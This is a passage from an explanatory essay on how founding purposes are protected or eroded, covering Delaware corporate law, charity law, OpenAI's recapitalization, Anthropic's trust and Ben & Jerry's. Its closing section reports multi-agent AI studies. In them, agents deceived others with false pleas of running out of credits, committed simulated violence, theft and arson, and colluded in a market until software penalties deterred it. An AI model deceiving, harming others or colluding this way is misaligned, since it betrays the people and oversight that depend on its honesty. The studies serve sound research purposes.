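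*Starkman* involved the delivery company UPS, whose charter required a supermajority to amend or delete a protected article. UPS restructured so that shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in a new parent company with a different charter. The old company became a subsidiary and kept its charter unchanged. The court held that nobody had amended or deleted anything, so the supermajority rule did not apply.

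These decisions make the law predictable, but they favour people with good lawyers. A member who read that changing the rent clause required 80 votes would be unlikely to guess that 61 could remove it by merging the cooperative into an empty company.

### Moving to another state

A company can also replace its charter by reincorporating in another state. Since 1999, Delaware has allowed a company to convert directly into one governed by another state's law. At first, every shareholder had to agree, including holders of nonvoting shares, so the procedure was useless to most large companies. In 2022 the legislature lowered the requirement to a majority of the voting shares.

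The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, used the new rule in 2024 to reincorporate in Nevada. Its chief executive, Jeff Green, held about 49% of the votes. The charter required two thirds of all votes to "amend or repeal" certain articles or to adopt anything inconsistent with them. Everyone agreed that the Nevada charter would be inconsistent with some of those articles. With Green in favour, a simple majority needed only about 2% of the other votes, whereas a two-thirds majority would have needed about 35%.

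Stephen Gunderson, a shareholder, argued that the move would in substance repeal the protected articles. Fioravanti ruled for the company because the clause used the language of charter amendments and did not mention mergers or conversions. Gunderson's lawyers had also conceded that the company could have moved to Nevada by merger without a two-thirds vote, which made it hard to explain why a conversion should need one. Morris James reports that nobody appealed and that the company moved.

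The Trade Desk's drafters had less warning than the ruling might suggest. When they wrote the clause in 2016, a conversion still required every shareholder's consent, so they had no reason to mention it. In 2022 the legislature anticipated this problem and extended existing clauses about mergers to cover conversions, but this didn't help The Trade Desk's clause, which mentioned neither. But *Avatex*, decided 18 years before the clause was written, had already shown drafters that they should mention mergers.

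Gunderson's case concerned only whether the company had the legal power to move. Delaware courts also ask whether directors and controlling shareholders used their power fairly. The courts normally defer to directors under the business judgment rule, but directors or controlling shareholders who stand to gain something important that other shareholders do not may have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair.

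*Maffei v. Palkon* (2025) applied this test to a move to Nevada by the travel company TripAdvisor and its parent. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Recent Developments in Delaware Law* (2026) reports that both boards expected the move to give directors more protection against lawsuits. For their motion to dismiss, the defendants conceded that Gregory Maffei, who chaired the parent, controlled both companies. Only 5.4% of minority shareholders at TripAdvisor and 30.4% at the parent supported the move, and neither proposal would have passed without Maffei's and the parent's votes.

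The Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless applied the business judgment rule. It held that protection against hypothetical future lawsuits was too speculative to count as a material benefit. Otherwise, the court reasoned, companies would have to prove that even buying liability insurance for their directors was fair. Dechert's *No Toll for Corporations Leaving Delaware on a Clear Day* adds that the court thought judges "ill-equipped" to weigh one state's company law against another's.

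The boards had acted on what the court called a "clear day", with no existing or threatened lawsuit to escape. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear Day Approval* notes that a company moving to avoid such a lawsuit may still face the stricter test. A controlling shareholder who plans ahead can therefore usually move the company, even if most other shareholders object. To prevent this, founders need a supermajority clause that expressly covers amendments, mergers and conversions.

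### The vote to give up a public benefit

In 2013 Delaware created the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. OpenAI's business and Anthropic use this form. At first, the statute itself made the purpose harder to amend, but the legislature weakened that protection in 2015 and removed it in 2020.

Suppose a public benefit corporation has 600 voting shares, held by investors, and 300 non-voting shares, held by its staff. If its charter has no special voting rules, removing the public purpose takes these votes:

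| Rules adopted in | Investors' votes needed (of 600) | Staff votes needed (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 400 | 200 |
| 2015 | 400 | None |
| 2020 | 301 | None |

The 2013 statute required approval from two thirds of every class of shares, including shares that normally carried no vote, so the staff could have saved the purpose even if every investor wanted to drop it. The 2015 amendment applied the two-thirds requirement only to voting shares, and the 2020 amendment replaced it with the ordinary majority rule in section 242.

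The same reforms made it easier to become a public benefit corporation. To convert, an ordinary company needed approval from 90% of every class of shares in 2013, two thirds of the voting shares in 2015 and a simple majority from 2020. The reforms probably encouraged some companies to try the form, since investors risk less on a public purpose that they can later remove. But they also let a company advertise a public purpose that has no more protection than any other clause in its charter.

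Founders can still write a two-thirds requirement into the charter, and section 242 then prevents a smaller vote from repealing it. The requirement also has to cover mergers. Until 2020, the statute itself required a two-thirds vote for a merger that would turn the owners' shares into shares of a company without the same public purpose. Since then, if a charter protects the purpose only against amendment, the company can get around that protection through a merger, the route UPS used.

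### Changes to Delaware law in 2026

Delaware's statute makes the state's company law, including later amendments, part of every company's charter. This is a modern version of the reserved power that Story suggested. The legislature used that power again in 2026.

Since 2023, companies listed on a stock exchange have been able to increase the number of shares they may issue if more votes are cast for the proposal than against it. In a company with 1,000 voting shares, a vote of 310 to 290 would pass under this rule but fail if the increase needed a majority of all shares, or 501. The lower threshold does not apply if the charter expressly requires something else, and shareholders and companies disagreed about what counted as an express requirement. In *Salama v. Simon* (2024), one such dispute in the Delaware courts, the charter provided that a majority of all the voting power "may" increase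 the number of shares. The plaintiff argued that this wording kept the higher threshold.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, in force since 1 August 2026, largely rules out that reading. A common clause lets a majority of all shares approve an increase. Such a clause no longer counts as an express requirement unless it specifically opts out of the lower vote or requires an even higher one. New shares usually carry votes, so a board that can issue more of them may be able to dilute the voting power of shareholders who support a founding purpose, much as the cooperative's majority could outvote its opponents by admitting 240 new members.

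Delaware can also change what shareholders may do about past conduct. In March 2025 it enacted Senate Bill 21, which protects directors and controlling shareholders from some conflict-of-interest lawsuits if they follow certain approval steps. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), the law also applies to earlier transactions, unless a case was already pending on 17 February 2025. A shareholder who objected to a 2024 deal but had not sued by then could therefore lose the claim.

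In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, decided on 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld both the protections and their retroactive effect (Perla, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*). Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that one of the two questions before the court was whether the legislature could eliminate claims that had already arisen. Both questions concerned Delaware's constitution, so the court did not have to reconsider the federal protection for contracts under which Dartmouth's trustees had won.

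## Outside bodies with a veto over a company's purpose

A supermajority clause lets shareholders drop a company's purpose if enough of them agree. Founders who don't trust future shareholders with that power can require the consent of somebody who neither runs the company nor has money in it. The housing cooperative, for instance, could issue a 121st share to a local housing charity. The share would earn nothing, and its only power would be a veto over changes to the rent clause, so the charity could block a move to market rents even if all 120 members voted for it. Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, did something similar in 2018, when it gave a foundation a small stake with a veto over any sale of the company.

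The founders then depend on the charity. Its trustees might lose interest in rents, or need money badly enough to sell their consent. If the trustees choose their own successors, bad trustees are hard to replace, but if the company's members choose them, the veto is worth very little. The veto is useless if the members can cancel the charity's share.

### How charity law ties money to a purpose

Charities have had an outside guardian for centuries. The people who run a charity must use its money for the purpose donors gave it for. The people it exists to help, such as the sick of a city, are usually too vague a group to enforce this duty in court, so the law gives that job to a public official, normally a state's attorney general in the United States. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Delaware's attorney general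 as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

Trustees cannot change a charitable purpose by vote alone. Under a doctrine called cy-près (roughly "as near as possible"), a court can redirect a gift to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible or impracticable. Courts have often read this doctrine narrowly. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million for charitable work in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. After Shell bought the oil company, the gift was worth several hundred million dollars, and the foundation in charge asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. A judge refused in 1986 because spending it all in Marin was still possible, even if it might have been inefficient.

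Many charities are corporations, and their directors can usually amend the charter much as company directors can. But the new purpose applies only to money the charity receives later, and the founders' purpose still governs the assets it already holds. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a Los Angeles charity had leased out its hospital and planned to spend much of the rent on clinics for the poor. A California court held that the charity's articles committed it to running a hospital, so it could not divert those assets to clinics, however worthy they were. Company law has no equivalent rule, so if a canal company's shareholders vote to build a railway, the company can spend its existing money on the railway.

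The weak point is the attorney general, who decides whether to act at all, usually has few lawyers for a great many charities, and is often a politician. In 2002 the trust behind a Pennsylvania school for poor children wanted to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company, partly to diversify its investments. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, obtained a court order against the sale, citing the harm to the town of Hershey. The trustees turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion and abandoned the sale. Fisher got the result he wanted, but the trust existed to run a school, and the sale might well have served the school better.

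### OpenAI as a charity with a business inside it

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. Under its certificate of incorporation, its purpose was to fund AI research for the benefit of the public, and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose. The nonprofit could still amend the certificate, and it has since reworded its mission.

In April 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles and not a charter in the legal sense. In it, OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. No outsider had to approve changes to these principles.

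Donations did not cover the cost of the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, and the cap for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. If one of them invested $10 million, they could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. Investors also accepted in writing that the mission came before their profits, and only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the business. On paper this was a very strong form of outside control, because the nonprofit ran the company, which gave it more power than a veto would.

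The nonprofit's board tested that control on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out. The directors explained themselves badly, and a board with better relations with the staff might have prevailed, so the episode is not conclusive evidence against the structure. But a board that can act only by risking the whole company will not act often.

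### The 2025 recapitalization

By late 2024, OpenAI wanted to convert its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and coordinated with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In May 2025, after what the Delaware Department of Justice calls "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI completed the conversion on those terms in October 2025.

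The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, and the caps on investors' returns ended. Under the old terms, the nonprofit was due whatever remained after investors and staff had reached their caps, which could have been nothing or nearly everything. It now shares in the company's value from the first dollar and has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The change probably leaves it better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, but worse off in the extreme case the caps were for, in which AGI makes the company worth many trillions.

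Besides the 26%, the nonprofit holds Class N shares, which let it appoint the company's directors. Jennings presented the result as a victory for the mission, and there is a good case for that, because OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. Neither attorney general had a formal veto over the plan, but they could go to court, and OpenAI evidently preferred to negotiate.

### What the California memorandum requires

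Bonta agreed not to object in return for a set of written commitments, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It has 28 clauses, and the other party is the nonprofit, so the state reaches the new company mainly through it. These clauses bear most directly on the purpose:

| Clause | Commitment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Applies only while it holds the Class N shares, which its board may give up |
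| 3 | The company's mission is identical to the nonprofit's | The nonprofit keeps its own mission "as of the Recapitalization" |
| 7 | The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create new shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions | Applies only while the nonprofit holds the Class N shares |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Other decisions can take profit into account |
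| 9–11 | A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of an AI model | The committee's authority can change after advance notice to the state |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of mission or control | The state's approval is not necessary |
| 27 | The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing | A later attorney general could agree |

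Suppose in 2035 the company wants to narrow its mission from benefiting all of humanity to benefiting its customers. The nonprofit has to approve the change in writing, but first it has to notify the attorney general. The 21 days start only once the notice includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. An attorney general who objects has to persuade a court. If the attorney general does nothing, the nonprofit can consent on the twenty-second day.

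The notice period therefore works like a timelock in a DAO, and has no effect unless someone acts during it. Three weeks is little time to prepare a lawsuit of this size, but it is enough to ask a judge for a temporary order. Bonta also reserved all the state's existing powers over charities, so the memorandum adds to those powers.

The nonprofit can veto changes to the company's mission, but it can also give up that veto. If its board surrendered the Class N shares, clause 7 would lapse, and the company could then change its mission by whatever vote its own charter required. The nonprofit's directors could not lawfully surrender the shares arbitrarily, because clause 5 and Delaware law oblige them to further the mission. A surrender would probably count as a change of control and so trigger the 21 days' notice, though clause 19 does not explicitly mention it. Bonta's successors could also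 argue that clause 3 still required identical missions, since that clause has no condition about shares.

The drafters dealt with mergers only in part. Clause 7 includes the phrase "by way of merger or otherwise", which is like the wording that decided the *Avatex* case, in its item on changes that harm the rights of the Class N shares, but not in its item on changing the mission. This gap is probably small, because the nonprofit must separately approve a sale of the company's main assets and many kinds of merger, and because it appoints the directors who would have to propose a merger.

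A more serious doubt is whether the nonprofit is outside the company. Within a year of the recapitalization, at least two of its directors, including the chair of the safety committee, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board, but all the others may sit on both. If the nonprofit had eight directors and six of them also sat on the company's board, the same six people could propose a change in one meeting and approve it in another. The memorandum requires annual training for these shared directors on their duties to each body, which seems a modest safeguard. In defence of the overlap, directors who know the business can judge it better, and the rupture of 2023 came from a board that had lost touch with the people it governed.

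In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Bracy and Orson Aguilar, writing for a coalition of more than 50 organizations, criticize the structure for the risks it creates for investors. The nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. It also has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase the company's charter does not define. They wanted regulators to make OpenAI disclose these risks before selling shares to the public, and they reported that California had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

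The nonprofit's control does not depend on its 26% stake, which is an advantage for anyone who wants the purpose to survive. As long as most of the nonprofit's wealth is in OpenAI shares, a decision to delay a profitable product also costs the nonprofit money. Selling the shares would remove that conflict and leave its veto intact.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars. In 2024 he sued, arguing that his donations had created a charitable trust and that Altman and others had broken it by turning OpenAI into a business. The Free Church minority had made much the same argument about its donors. OpenAI replied that Musk had attached no such conditions, had himself supported a for-profit structure in 2017, and now owned a competing AI company.

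In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's conversion while Musk's case continued. In May 2026 the court dismissed Musk's claims because he had brought them too late. It did not decide whether the donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one, so neither side can cite the case as a ruling on OpenAI's purpose. A successful appeal would only allow a court to consider that question.

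Time limits on lawsuits work poorly when a founding purpose erodes gradually. A donor who sues at the first small step may have little to complain of, but by the time the direction is obvious, the important step may be too old to challenge. The limits still have good reasons behind them, since memories fade and thousands of employees and investors had organized their affairs around OpenAI's business arm since 2019. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, which is one reason the attorney general can succeed where a private donor fails.

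### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

No charity controls Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if the directors ignore its public purpose, but no attorney general oversees the company on humanity's behalf. The founders instead created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect that purpose. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors make a profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who would choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority.

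Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters only | No |
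| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The letters do not match OpenAI's. Class N carries control at OpenAI and almost no votes at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google hold it.

US regulators declared the registration effective on 18 November 2026, according to the company's pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026), and the sale closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders alone hold a majority of the general vote, so public shareholders cannot outvote them.

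A change to Anthropic's purpose would normally need the approval of both the founders and the four directors elected by the trust. Shareholders cannot start a charter amendment, so if the founders wanted to delete the words about the benefit of humanity, those directors could refuse to propose the amendment. The founders would use their 50.1% to vote down a deletion that the directors wanted and they did not. This protection is stronger than most public benefit corporations have, because the investors with the clearest interest in dropping the purpose cannot do so even if they all agree.

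Anthropic's trust has no direct veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes an opaque trust that can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, under the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors, who must then use their own judgement and balance the company's purpose against shareholders' interests. The trustees can replace a director who disappoints them, but by then the board may have made an irreversible decision.

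The trust's majority is also weaker than its four of seven seats suggest. Zinner notes that one of the four requires a further approval, so the trust can fill only three seats entirely as it likes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the position in early October, reports that another of the four had been vacant since a director resigned in May. Leaving that seat empty weakened the trust without any amendment to the charter, because its directors then held only three of the six occupied seats and the chief executive could break a tie.

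The trustees choose their own successors, as Dartmouth's did, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four in office in October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That distinction matters if the hard decision is technical, such as whether a model is safe to release. Independence and experience of public life may matter more than technical expertise if the decision is whether to abandon the purpose for money.

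Anthropic has reworded its purpose at least once. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter promised advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions use different words. The current purpose is AI for humanity's "long-term benefit". The change looks harmless, and the new wording is arguably more demanding, but it shows that the company could change its purpose by ordinary amendment in its early years.

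### Who can change or end Anthropic's trust

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it called the trust an experiment and said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody outside could assess the trust until Anthropic published the details. If shareholders could easily overrule the trustees, the trust might be unable to do anything the shareholders disliked. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later examined a clause in an earlier charter that Anthropic might have meant. One of the clause's thresholds was 85% of the general voting power, not counting the trust's own shares.

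Just before the offering, Anthropic's charter appeared to protect the trust well. loops found that converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other share classes. Nothing in the charter let shareholders override the trustees, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which loops called on Anthropic to publish. The charter also referred to a separate unpublished voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust could appoint.

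On Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, the offering's new terms let the founders and employees overrule the trust only by acting together, and public investors cannot overrule it. The trust's share has no expiry date, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes provisions for what happens if that class of stock ceases to exist. The company's stated aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Without that stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the public benefit purpose, but the trust would no longer choose most of the directors.

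Insiders can therefore remove Anthropic's outside guardian. There are reasons to give them this power. Many of the staff joined because of the mission, their Class E shares earn nothing, and an override that requires two groups to agree is harder to abuse than one that requires a single majority. A trust that nobody could correct would also be dangerous, since its trustees answer to no electorate and could themselves drift from the purpose. But founders and employees also own shares that do earn money. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the staff sided with him. Anthropic's rules give a similar alliance a lawful way to win. This is more orderly than what happened at OpenAI, but no safer for the purpose if the alliance is wrong.

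The balance will shift as the founders leave. Their share survives even if they give away nearly all their other stock. If most of them cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the public shareholders would decide. According to Lichtenberg, the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows takeover attempts. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

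### Ben & Jerry's independent board

No one has made a determined attempt to get around either OpenAI's memorandum or Anthropic's new charter. Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker known for its political campaigns, has had an independent board to protect its purpose for much longer. The merger agreement created the board when the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, and Unilever could appoint only a minority of its members. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations.

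The arrangement worked fairly quietly for two decades, until a decision fell under both the board's authority and Unilever's. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by moving pension money out of Unilever, and in June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which could keep selling there. The independent board sued, arguing that where the brand appeared was a matter of social mission. Unilever argued that selling a business was a matter of finance and operations. Both readings were reasonable. A federal judge refused to stop the sale, finding that the board had not shown irreparable harm, and the parties settled that December.

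In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking statements about Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had also decided to remove the chief executive over his support for the social mission. Unilever denied wrongdoing. Jerry Greenfield, one of the two founders, resigned in September 2025, saying that the independence promised in 2000 was gone.

In fairness to Unilever, it had bought a company whose board it could not replace, and that board was taking positions that cost Unilever money and customers elsewhere. The independent directors had no responsibility for those losses. But the founders had sold on the understanding that the board would sometimes be inconvenient. Unilever had agreed to that in writing and presumably paid a price that reflected it.

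Unilever separated its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. That month, Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on the terms of Ben & Jerry's independent directors, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. Magnum had already declared Mittal unfit to serve after an audit of the brand's charitable foundation, a finding she rejected as an attempt to discredit her. The limit meant that Magnum was deciding how long its own supervisors could stay, though term limits of this length are common and easy to defend in most companies. The housing cooperative could do the same to its charity by leaving the veto over rents in the charter and writing new rules about who may be a trustee.

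## Groups of AI agents that amend their own constitutions

Researchers can give several groups of AI agents the same founding text and see within weeks how each group changes it, whereas disputes over company charters take years and can't be repeated. So far, though, the experiments have mostly measured how well the groups perform, which is little evidence of whether their founding rules last.

### How such a group works

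Each agent in these groups is a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending a message or casting a vote. Before each turn, the model reads a prompt, a text that describes its role, its situation and the rules. Researchers usually call the shared rules a constitution. A typical amendment takes four steps:

1. An agent proposes new wording.
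2. The agents with a vote decide whether to adopt it.
3. Software counts the votes and updates the constitution.
4. The agents find the new text in their prompts, or look it up, from then on.

At that point the rule is still only text. Another program may block or penalize actions that break it, or nothing may enforce it.

*Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) studies teams of Qwen-based agents that solve tasks such as web research and then revise their own roles, prompts and constitution. In one arrangement, every agent may propose changes and all the proposals are adopted. In another, the agents review each other's proposals and the changes are decided by tally. In a third, a chairman alone proposes and decides. In the arrangements that worked best, authority moved to the most capable member and the others took smaller roles.

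After each round of changes, the old and new teams attempt the same 20 test problems, and software restores the old version if the new one does clearly worse. For example, if the old team solved ten, the new team must solve at least nine for the changes to stay. This works as a veto on damaging amendments, but the test measures only performance, so a team that deleted a founding rule would still pass if it solved nine problems.

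### Five worlds with the same constitution

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that ran for 15 days with ten agents in each. The towns had the same map, roles and rules, and differed only in the models behind the agents. Four used a single model each: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth used all four. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out.

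The founding constitution had five articles, on subjects such as the duty to vote and how to earn credits. Article 1 begins "This Constitution is not final" and allows amendments if at least 70% of all agents vote for them. With ten agents alive, an amendment needed seven votes. The same rule covered every article, including Article 1, so on paper seven agents could have lowered the threshold.

| World | Articles added | Agents alive at the end | Violence, as the researchers rated it | Verified deceptions |
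|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 32 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Mixed | 15 | 3 | Medium | 12 |
| Gemini | 12 | 10 | Extreme | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | 0 | Extreme | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | Low | 0 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. A 70% threshold does little to protect a founding rule when nearly all votes are in favour.

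The number of new articles does not measure compliance, as Akkil and colleagues point out. It also counts only additions, so it does not show whether any group rewrote or deleted one of the five founding articles. The platform rewarded lawmaking, since each agent had to keep up its "influence" and getting proposals accepted was one way to do so. Some of the 32 articles may reflect that incentive more than any view about how the town should run.

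The Claude world had no recorded crimes (successful punches, thefts or arson), but it had the most verified deception. Typically, an agent told others it had run out of credits and would shut down, when the ledger showed it still had some. A language model flagged suspicious messages, and the researchers checked them against the world's records. The totals exaggerate the number of separate lies, because a false plea to five agents counted five times. The Grok agents also had less time to deceive anyone, because they all died within four days.

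The table leaves out another 11 flagged messages from the Claude world. They belonged to declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the others would respond. The articles on testable claims rewarded such experiments, which gave agents a reason to spread falsehoods. It is unclear whether any of the deception broke the founding constitution. The researchers list deception among the acts they prohibited, but none of the five founding articles bans it.

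In the mixed world, agents sometimes lost track of what they had decided. One agent, Flora, announced that Article 15 was active although the voters had rejected it. The town hall also recorded a proposal to create a new agent, Lux, as implemented. The survivors published a letter welcoming Lux, but Lux never appeared.

The same rules also affected the same model differently depending on its neighbours. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves, but in 0.4% in the mixed world. A Claude agent that had committed no crimes in its own world stole twice from Flora, who had burned down its home. Founders who test a constitution on one set of members may therefore learn little about how it will work after others join.

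These figures come from one run per world, although repeated runs had the same general outcomes. The researchers chose the models partly for their low cost, and more capable models might behave differently. All the authors work for Emergence AI, which built the platform, so they have an interest in showing that long simulations reveal what shorter tests miss.

### Agent-written rules and fixed rules

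*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares constitutions that agents wrote for themselves with constitutions they received and could not change. Each group had six agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The clearest results come from a public goods game, in which each player receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally.

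With six players, each token in the pool becomes 1.5 tokens, of which the contributor gets back only 0.25. Each player therefore does best by contributing nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, they all finish the round with 15 tokens, compared with 10 if no one contributes.

Some groups played without a constitution. Others started with a blank one and could add rules by majority vote every ten turns. The remaining groups received a finished constitution that a search program had written in advance. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A language model rewrites candidate constitutions, simulated groups try them out, and the program builds mostly on the highest-scoring ones. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan co-wrote both papers, so they were testing their own method.

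The score combines three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

S = 0.5 × P + 0.3 × V − 0.2 × C, or zero if the result is negative

- P is productivity, which in this game depends on how fully players use the pool.
- V is the share of agents that survive to the end.
- C is harm, which here means free-riding on teammates.

The game eliminates the poorest player every ten rounds, so at most a third survive and the highest possible score is about 0.6. The groups with the fixed constitution averaged 0.744 in productivity. With a third surviving and no free-riding, that productivity gives a score of 0.372 + 0.1 = 0.472.

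The researchers then changed the multiplier but kept the same fixed constitution:

| Pool multiplier | No constitution | Agent-written rules | Fixed constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, contributing reduces the group's total. If everyone puts in all 10 tokens, each player gets back 7.5. The fixed constitution still required players to contribute everything and punish anyone who gave less, because the search program had designed it for a multiplier of 1.5. The agents who wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and adapt to it.

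Punishment was one reason the fixed constitution did so well at first. A player could spend one token to take three from someone else, and the constitution instructed players to do this to anyone who contributed less than the maximum. None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules, including the ten that played this game, proposed anything similar. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. But one agent-written rule they quote imposes a 5% penalty for low contributions, so the reluctance may apply only to punishments that members have to pay for and carry out themselves.

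None of this tests whether agents will keep a founding constitution when they have the power to amend it. The agents who could amend their rules had no founding text, and those who had one could not amend it.

Niranjani and colleagues suggest that future work start with the searched constitution and then let agents amend it. That would come closer to testing loyalty, but the results would still need interpretation. A group that dropped the contribution rule at a multiplier of 0.75 would be correcting a mistake, like the six friends fixing their withdrawal limit.

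### Rules in prompts and rules in software

Emergence World enforced some of its rules through software. For instance, agents could vote only at the town hall, and attempts to vote elsewhere failed. The bans on violence, theft and arson existed only as text. To see whether agents would commit these crimes, the researchers gave every agent tools for doing so and stated in the tool descriptions that the acts were illegal. The Gemini and Grok agents used these tools often.

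The two kinds of rule compete directly in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). In its simulated market, two language models each run a company and repeatedly decide how much of several products to make. Making more of a product lowers its price, so both companies can earn more if they divide the products between them instead of competing. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions:

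- The companies had no rules against collusion.
- A constitution in their prompts prohibited it.
- Software looked for signs of collusion in the market results and applied penalties from a published list.

Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs without rules to 5.6% with enforcement. Putting the constitution in the prompts did not reliably reduce collusion. The enforcement software did not block or rewrite the companies' decisions, so it worked by making collusion costly. The runs covered six combinations of models, some from different providers, so the result is less likely to depend on one model. But the researchers were testing their own framework, and seven of the nine belong to DEXAI – Icaro Lab, where it was partly developed.

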